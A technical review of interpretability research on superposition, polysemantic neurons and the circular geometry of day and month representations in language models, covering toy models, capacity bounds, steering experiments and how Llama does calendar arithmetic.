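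Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature is present with probability p, and its value when present is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the opposed pair has an average squared error of p²/3. Representing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. If p is 5%, the pair's error is 0.0008, against 0.016 for representing only one feature. If both features are always present, the pair's error is 0.33, against 0.08, so representing only one is better.

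*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) rebuilt the toy model and measured this switch with 40 features in 20 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the vectors barely overlapped, which left room for only 20 of them. When each feature was absent 30% of the time, 74% of the features shared dimensions, and when each was absent 80% of the time, none had a dimension to itself. In a separate run, Bal weighted some features more heavily in the training error. With 32 features and eight dimensions, the network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten.

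### Five features in two dimensions

With more features, the vectors spread out in regular shapes, which Bal compares to the positions of electric charges that repel one another on a sphere. In two dimensions, five features form a pentagon, with neighbouring vectors 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. If the vectors all have length one, their dot products are 0.31 and −0.81.

When feature 1 is present with a value of 1, the network computes (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) before the bias and ReLU. ReLU alone removes the two negative numbers. A bias of −0.31 on every output also removes the two positive ones, but it reduces the signal from 1 to 0.69. The same bias has mixed results when two features are present at once:

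| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are both present, the output contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, and neither 1 nor 3. Increasing the vectors' squared length to 1.45 and scaling the bias in proportion restores the output for a single feature from 0.69 to 1, but any feature with a value below 0.31 still produces no output.

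The angles in the pentagon don't reflect similarity in meaning. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours only because five vectors had to fit into a plane, and another training run could just as well put feature 4 next to feature 1.

### Features that occur together

The features of language models are arranged quite differently, in circles, such as the one for the months, and in clusters of related meanings. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, attribute the difference to the toy model's features being unrelated to one another. They trained the same kind of network on over 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs long. Each feature stood for one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and had the value 1 if the word appeared in the passage. The input records only which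 words are present, not their order, but the researchers know exactly what the features are.

Prieto and colleagues found that interference can be constructive. If "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", an overlap between their vectors lets "December" add to the reading of "Christmas" when both are present. In the simpler case without the ReLU, the best linear network projects the data onto its m leading principal components, which makes WᵀW a projection matrix. If the features are correlated strongly enough for these components to capture all the variation, the network reconstructs the data perfectly even though the vectors overlap.

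Take twelve months whose correlations depend only on how far apart they are in the year, and compress them into two dimensions. The projection places the vectors evenly around a circle, and the overlap between months i and j is

wᵢ · wⱼ = (1/6) cos(2π(i − j)/12).

Suppose that a passage is about winter, so that January is 1 above its average, July is 1 below, and the other months follow a cosine curve between them. The output for January is then a sum of twelve contributions:

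| Month | Overlap with January | Value relative to average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 |
| February, December | 0.144 | 0.87 | 0.125 each |
| March, November | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.042 each |
| April, October | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May, September | −0.083 | −0.5 | 0.042 each |
| June, August | −0.144 | −0.87 | 0.125 each |
| July | −0.167 | −1 | 0.167 |

The contributions add up to 1, the correct value, but only a sixth comes from January itself. The rest comes from the neighbouring months and from the scarcity of summer months, which contribute positively because their overlaps with January and their values are both negative. The arrangement works badly for inputs that break the pattern. If January alone is above average, its output is only 0.167, barely more than February's 0.144. If all twelve months are equally above average, their contributions cancel.

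Constructive interference also needs much smaller weights. Each month's vector has a squared length of 1/6, so the total for all twelve is 2. In general, the squared lengths in such a projection add up to m, the number of dimensions. A network that relies on ReLU to filter out interference needs vectors of about length one, so its total is about d, the number of features. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference. Tight compression favours it too, because when vectors are too crowded, filtering out the interference also removes most of the signal. Twelve vectors of length one in a plane would have overlaps of 0.87 with their neighbours, and a bias large enough to remove these would leave only 0.13 of the signal.

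Prieto and colleagues tested how networks arrange twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which takes at least six dimensions for twelve features. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction.

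Clusters in the network trained on text show a similar pattern. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed distinct groups, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the groups were weaker, but they reappeared with weight decay. This evidence is more a visual impression than a measurement, because it comes from UMAP plots, which flatten many dimensions into two while trying to keep nearby points together. The months provide firmer evidence. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, their vectors formed a circle, and a linear decoder without a ReLU recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

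Constructive interference and filtering can also work together on a single word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get directions of their own. The network could barely reconstruct any of these words when given it alone (R² near zero), but did much better in real passages (R² above 0.5). It reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81% of the test passages containing the word than when given the word alone. When related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU keep the network from outputting "Beatles".

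Different groups of words lose their arrangement at different numbers of dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months became orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals were still in order. At 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. The network is far simpler than a language model, and Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

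### How many features fit

The toy networks use the same vector to represent a feature and to read it. Garg and colleagues allow the two vectors to differ and ask how many dimensions a network needs to represent d features if at most k are active at once. Their bounds assume that every feature's reading must be within a fixed error of its true value, for every combination of k active features.

Suppose a network represents d features, of which at most k are active at once. If the reading method can be non-linear, a classical result from signal processing shows that about k × log(d/k) dimensions are enough. If each feature must be readable with a probe vector, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² × log d dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) × log(d/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions,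 but linear reading requires many more dimensions when k is large.

Random unit vectors show that this many dimensions suffice. Their dot products are typically about 1/√m. If every dot product is below ε/k, then k active features can together disturb a reading by at most ε, so m must be somewhat above k²/ε². The factor log d ensures that even the largest dot product among all the pairs stays within the limit. With the constants from the proof, about 22,000 dimensions are enough for a million features with ten active at once, if an error below 0.5 is acceptable. Raising the number of features to a trillion only doubles the number of dimensions needed, but having twenty active features instead of ten quadruples it.

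This guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. For a typical combination, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the error in this example would be about √(10/22,000), or 0.02. A real network could therefore use far fewer dimensions if occasional errors are acceptable.

The proof that linear reading needs so many dimensions runs as follows:

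1. Put the dot products of all d probes with all d representation vectors in a square table. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, so that each probe reads its own feature.
2. Because the vectors have only m entries, the table has a rank of at most m. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal if m is too small.
3. The same holds for the smaller table formed by any sufficiently large group of features. Every such group therefore contains an interfering pair, and a theorem about graphs then implies that some probe has large dot products with at least 2k other features.
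4. At least k of these dot products have the same sign. Activating those k features together pushes the reading past the permitted error.

Garg and colleagues extend this bound to yes/no features and to probes with a bias and an activation function such as ReLU. Adding the bias and activation function does not significantly increase the number of features that fit.

The bounds do little to constrain the angles between representation vectors. Garg and colleagues construct a set of features whose representation vectors all point in almost the same direction, yet linear probes can tell them apart. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, c₂, … and add the same long vector to each. If each c vector has length 1 and the shared vector has length 3 and is orthogonal to them, each sum has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10, and two sums have a dot product of about 9, so their cosine is about 0.9.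 The probes contain a different shared vector, orthogonal to the first, so the first shared vector does not affect their outputs. This arrangement requires long vectors. If no representation or probe vector is longer than 1 and the permitted error is close to zero, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions, and each feature's probe must nearly coincide with its representation vector.

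This conclusion does not apply to the circle of months because text does not contain every combination of features. If the combinations that cause errors are rare, a network can use overlaps that would cause too many errors for independent features.

### What neurons reveal about superposition

Much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks came from neurons. In a transformer, a neuron is a hidden unit of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer. It computes a number from the activation it receives, then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the activation. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain this, because a network with more features than neurons has to use the same neuron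 for several features.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features lie along the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are orthogonal and fit into two dimensions without interference, yet the first neuron responds to both.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls this a misreading because no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata also retrained the image network, InceptionV1, with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared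 with 99 to 100% in the new version. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron's history can explain some apparent mixtures. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as a single job.

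Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

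The small share of necessary neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone explaining a prediction of the largest model neuron by neuron would therefore have about 20 times as many neurons to examine.

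In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the activation as well as what they respond to. They translated each neuron's output vector into words with the Jacobian lens, which averages the network's Jacobians over many positions in text to estimate what a vector contributes to the output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two questions that look unrelated, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

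Whether the John neuron has one meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, including responding to a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another. The John neuron doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays a single causal role. Two other results concern how useful neurons are, rather than what they mean. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods.

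Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the activations would still contain superposition. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, each of which adds its own vector to an activation with several thousand entries, so these vectors have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects well-trained models that are close to full capacity to have superposition in the activations passed between layers but not in the neurons, partly because superposition in both places would create too much interference.

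*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how superposition makes two components with overlapping vectors seem strongly connected even if the connection is useless or harmful. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens because the features at the two ends were never active together.

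### What an angle can reflect

The angle between two features may reflect shared meaning, a limited number of dimensions or the way the network was trained. Prieto and colleagues' artificial experiment kept the correlations among twelve features fixed while the number of dimensions changed. In two dimensions, the features lie on a circle, where neighbours have a cosine of 0.87 and opposite features −1. In twelve dimensions, both cosines are close to zero because the features no longer have to overlap to fit. If language models behave similarly, two models of different sizes could learn the same facts about the months and still arrange them differently.

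Incomplete training can make features overlap even when their meanings are unrelated and the network has enough dimensions to separate them. Bal gave a network 20 dimensions for 20 features, enough for all of them to be orthogonal. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Each feature had appeared too rarely in the first 1,500 steps for the network to finish separating it from the others. Rare concepts in a language model might look related for the same reason, so comparisons of angles should account for how often the concepts occur.

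Comparing the geometry with co-occurrence can help tell these cases apart when the data are available. If the months' vectors form a circle and their correlations in the text do too, constructive interference is a plausible explanation. An orderly arrangement of features that do not occur together needs a different explanation. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, and linear probes fitted to the coordinates of some cities located the others with an R² of 0.98.

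The map exists because the task requires coordinates, which the network can easily subtract to compute a direction. Prieto and colleagues call the coordinates value-coding features because they represent how far north or east a city is, rather than whether a particular city is present. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the coordinate directions and replaced everything else in the city vectors with its average, and to 22.4% when they removed the coordinate directions instead.

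## Days of the week and months of the year

A circle represents the days of the week better than a single direction does. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be farthest apart, although they are neighbours. A circle keeps every day next to both of its neighbours, but it needs two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in language models for both days and months. Later researchers traced the circles to word counts and steered a model along them, but others found that the same model does calendar arithmetic in a different way.

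### Features that need two dimensions

Two coordinates describe any arrangement of points in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is more than two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

1. The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
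2. The parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog if each breed has its own direction and a word names only one.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it, either by making its coordinates independent or by making one coordinate constant for many of its points. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), form an irreducible feature. If a day's first coordinate is −0.90, its second must be 0.43 (Thursday) or −0.43 (Friday), so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. No coordinate can stay constant for many of the days either, because a straight line passes through at most two of the seven points.

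Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each cloud of points comes to meeting the conditions. They measured the first by finding the rotation at which one coordinate gives the least information about the other, and the second by finding the narrow band around a line that contains the most points.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features in GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B. Such an autoencoder can use only a few vectors at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar vectors instead of two axes. To recover these circles, the researchers grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on the two measures combined. The circles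 appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the group was active, which also set the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three groups by eye, and they don't know why they found so few others they could interpret. Both measures are also purely statistical, so a high score does not show that the model uses the feature.

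### Moving a day around its circle

Researchers tested whether models use their circular arrangements of days and months by giving them questions such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though it has both circles, so a model can have a circular arrangement without being able to use it to count forward.

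The intervention on the two larger models had four steps:

1. Reduce the activations at the word "Monday" (or whichever day the question names) to their top five principal components, and fit a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle.
2. Replace the day's position with that of another day, such as Thursday.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of the original day remains.
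4. Compare the score of the original answer with the score of the answer that would be right for the new day.

In early layers, this changed the scores almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question. Moving the activation in Mistral to points across the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, showed that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

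The plane found by the autoencoder was nearly as good for changing the model's answer as the probe fitted to the questions, and it transferred better across layers. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in the autoencoder's plane put the new answer 2.01 points ahead of the original on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 points, while the probe had almost no effect.

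These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the day from its position on the circle, but they do not show how the model then adds two days to it.

### Why word counts produce waves

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the circles to a regularity in text. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the time between them, so the rate for January and March is about the same as for June and August. The paper calls this translation symmetry because moving both months by the same amount barely changes the rate.

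Four seasons are enough to show why this gives a circle. Suppose that M, the bounded co-occurrence measure that Nava and Wyart applied to WordNet, has these values:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, moved one place to the right. Multiplying the table by the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is the same wave at 0.8 times the height. The wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also shrinks to 0.8 times its height, and the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks to 0.2 times. Patterns that keep their shape in this way are the principal components of word vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. The seasons' coordinates, after subtracting the average vector, are the waves scaled by the square roots of these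 factors:

| Season | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two components put the seasons on a circle in calendar order, and the third bends the circle up and down.

The same argument works for any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. The components are always waves, in pairs that complete one cycle per year, two cycles per year and so on. In Wikipedia, the months' co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For a large number of words, the height of the wave with n cycles is then proportional to

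1 / √(1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ determines how slowly co-occurrence falls and the year has length 2. If σ is 0.5, the once-a-year wave is about 1.8 times as high as the twice-a-year wave. The slowest waves therefore dominate, which is why a plot of the top two components shows a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words network gives a circle of months for much the same reason.

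### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The circle of months can form without data on how often months appear with one another. Karkada and colleagues built a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and removed the entries for every pair of months, as if no passage had mentioned two of them. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors were close to the deleted values. The researchers left out "May", which is also a common verb.

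The missing information survives in other words, as it did when Korchinski and colleagues deleted the word pairs behind analogies. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ of the year, and that the season affects each word separately:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)).

The function g is the same for all seasonal words and is highest at zero. Averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence ratio that depends only on the time between two words' peaks, so all seasonal words share one set of waves. Deleting the months' co-occurrences with each other affects only 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

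A control supports this explanation. The months' order reappeared without any month–month entries when the analysis used only the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

The experiment edited a table of counts rather than retraining a language model on text without pairs of months. Unlike fixed word vectors, a language model's representations can also change with context. If the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

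### Waves from merely smooth data

This explanation also makes a plot of a circle less impressive, because principal components can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability study of networks trained on nuclear physics, describes these "phantom oscillations", which Shinn had analysed in 2023. Noise, smooth change over time or space, and small shifts between observations can all produce them. Each component has its own frequency, and the one with the lowest frequency explains the most variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording warn that such methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

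The years of a century don't form a cycle, but a plot of them can easily be mistaken for most of a ring, because neighbouring years occur in similar contexts. If x runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, the theory of Karkada and colleagues gives, in the simplest case, components proportional to sin(πx/2) and cos(πx). Since cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), the years lie on a parabola, with the first and last years far apart at its two ends.

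An orderly curve in a plot of principal components shows only that neighbouring days or months have similar vectors. A closed curve is stronger evidence of a cycle, because December then lies as close to January as to November, which smoothness alone would not produce.

The finer bends in a curve do not necessarily have meaning. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) takes vectors arranged around a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar only to its near neighbours, and keeps only the five strongest components. This creates bands of spurious similarity between vectors that are far apart on the circle and makes the curve ripple.

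A ring that appears in a plot can be checked against other measurements. *Context Is King* (2026) studies rings that a prompt imposes on concepts, and scores how closely the similarities among activations match those of an ideal ring. Across eight models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how clean the ring looked in a plot of principal components, and 0.83 with how accurately the models named a concept's neighbours. Accuracy does not depend on the plot, though eight models is a small sample for a correlation.

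### Distance along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that Mistral's circles of days and months weave up and down in three dimensions, like the circle of seasons above. Such bends make straight-line distance misleading, since two points can be close in space and far apart along the curve. The paper gives a condition under which distance along the curve has a clear meaning.

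Suppose that activations have length one, and that for nearby values of a concept, such as two dates a few days apart, the cosine between their activations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 × cosine, or 2 − 2g(d²).
2. Identical values have a cosine of 1, so for small d, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0) × d², where the slope g′(0) is negative.
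3. The straight-line distance is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) × d.
4. A path along the curve consists of many such small steps, so its length is √(−2g′(0)) times the distance the concept has travelled.

The cosine only has to behave this way locally. For a plain circle, where d is the angle, the slope is −1/2 and the factor is 1. Opposite points are then 3.14 apart along the circle but only 2 apart in a straight line.

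For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along their curve in almost perfect order but were unevenly spaced. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 after replacing each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the ordinary one failed, which makes the fit less convincing than a prediction would be. The dates also fitted only after the researchers reduced the vectors to their first few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too.

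### Curves for activations and for answers

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether distance along such a curve predicts what a model does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and called this average a centroid. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they drew a smooth curve through the centroids.

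The researchers drew a second curve through the model's answers. Each point on it is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. The distance between two points is the straight-line distance between the square roots of their probabilities, divided by √2. An answer that gives Monday a probability of 1 and an answer that gives Tuesday a probability of 1 are at distance 1, the maximum.

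Distances along the first curve matched distances along the second much better than straight-line distances between activations did:

| Concept | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These figures are less surprising than they look. For letters and ages, the researchers took the order from the concepts themselves, so roughly even steps along each curve would be enough for a correlation near 1. Even unrelated points can produce this result. Random vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space are nearly all the same distance apart. If four points A, B, C and D are each at distance 1 from the others, a path through them in order puts B, C and D at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from A along the path. These distances match perfectly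 between any two such paths, even in different spaces, while the straight-line distances are all equal and predict nothing. Drawing both curves through the same shuffled order would show how much of the 0.999 depends on the model. For days, only seven of the points compared on each curve are averages of real data, and the rest are interpolated.

### Steering around the curve

Steering is a stronger test. An ordinary steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so it cuts across the inside of a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius one, Thursday is three sevenths of a turn away, at 154 degrees. The point halfway along the straight line between them has a length of cos(77°), or 0.22. It points between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its dot product with each is only 0.20, compared with 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. If the model's scores were five times these dot products,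 Tuesday and Wednesday would get 29% each, Monday and Thursday 14% each, and the other three days the remaining 14%. Tuesday and Wednesday would get 48% each at the point halfway along the arc, which has a length of one.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered between pairs of centroids in 50 steps, once along the straight line and once along the curve, and averaged the results over 16 questions. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-consecutive days. For some concepts, unrelated words became more likely near the middle of the line than any single answer of the correct kind.

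A flat circle would not produce such jumps, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would have a slightly higher dot product with Tuesday and Wednesday than with the other days. The jumps are easier to explain if each day also has its own direction. If all seven days were orthogonal unit vectors, the midpoint would have a dot product of 0.5 with Monday and Thursday and zero with the rest. The bends in the curve may therefore matter as much as the circle.

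To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers compared each output p with the nearest point q on the curve of answers:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

The distance is 0 if the two are identical. An even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 from a certain Monday. Adding up these distances along a path gives what they call its energy:

| Concept | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
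|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line scored 2.8 times as high as the curve. However, straight-line steering replaced the entire activation, while steering along the curve replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest, which may account for some of the difference. The curve was also designed to pass exactly through the labelled centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. A fairer comparison would use a path of straight segments through the same centroids, which would show whether the curve's shape matters or only the points it passes through.

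The reverse experiment avoids some of these problems. An optimiser searched for activations that would produce 20 chosen points along the curve of answers. The search started from a straight line, and its objective did not reward staying near the activation curve. The resulting paths still bent towards that curve. Their R² with it was 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, against 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The search covered only the 32 directions in which the activations vary most, which excluded many other paths that might have produced the same answers.

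Similar results hold beyond calendars. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long sequences of words that followed a random walk on an invented 5 × 5 grid. By steering along a fitted surface, they moved the model's predictions sideways across the grid without shifting them up or down. In a network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering along a straight line blurred it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports equally smooth changes for colours and temperatures.

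In the language tasks, the researchers knew the concept's values and their order in advance, and the answer was always one of those values. They have not tested concepts such as refusal or flattery, for which nobody can list the values or label a centroid for each one.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points between the seven days on the circle also have meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moved the day's activation towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday, which suggests that the circle may represent continuous time.

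Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring at layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, probably because few layers remain to sharpen it.

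They also measured how strongly small changes to the layer-2 activation affect layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier work had found such low sensitivity around naturally occurring activations, but low sensitivity does not prove that an activation occurs naturally. Part of the pattern also came from the scores of the day names.

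The time of day was represented almost entirely outside the ring of days. In sentences with explicit clock times, the main direction for the hour was at 88 degrees to the plane of the days. Changing the hour moved a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. For prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the same distance along the part of the difference between early and late times that lies outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

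Uncertainty about the day doesn't put activations in the gaps between days either. When a sentence changed from pointing firmly to Monday to pointing equally to two days, its activation moved along one day's radius towards the centre of the ring, not around the ring towards the other day. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Most of this spread came from a shift that the preceding text applied to all seven days alike. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven clusters with few activations between them.

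There is good evidence that the days are arranged in order around the ring, but a position halfway between two days seems to have no meaning of its own. Days are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or age might give a different result.

### Adding in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not go halfway around the circle from August, although small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, do compute with circles.

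Researchers used a method that learns which small part of an activation holds a given piece of information, then swaps that part between two prompts. At the last token, the starting month and the number of months to add were both available just before the multilayer perceptron in layer 18, and the answer was available just after it. But probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

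Swapping activations between different kinds of question gave more direct evidence. When the researchers inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. In the other direction, inserting "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month. The sums 3 and 15 also remained distinct, although both correspond to March and would share one point on a circle of twelve months.

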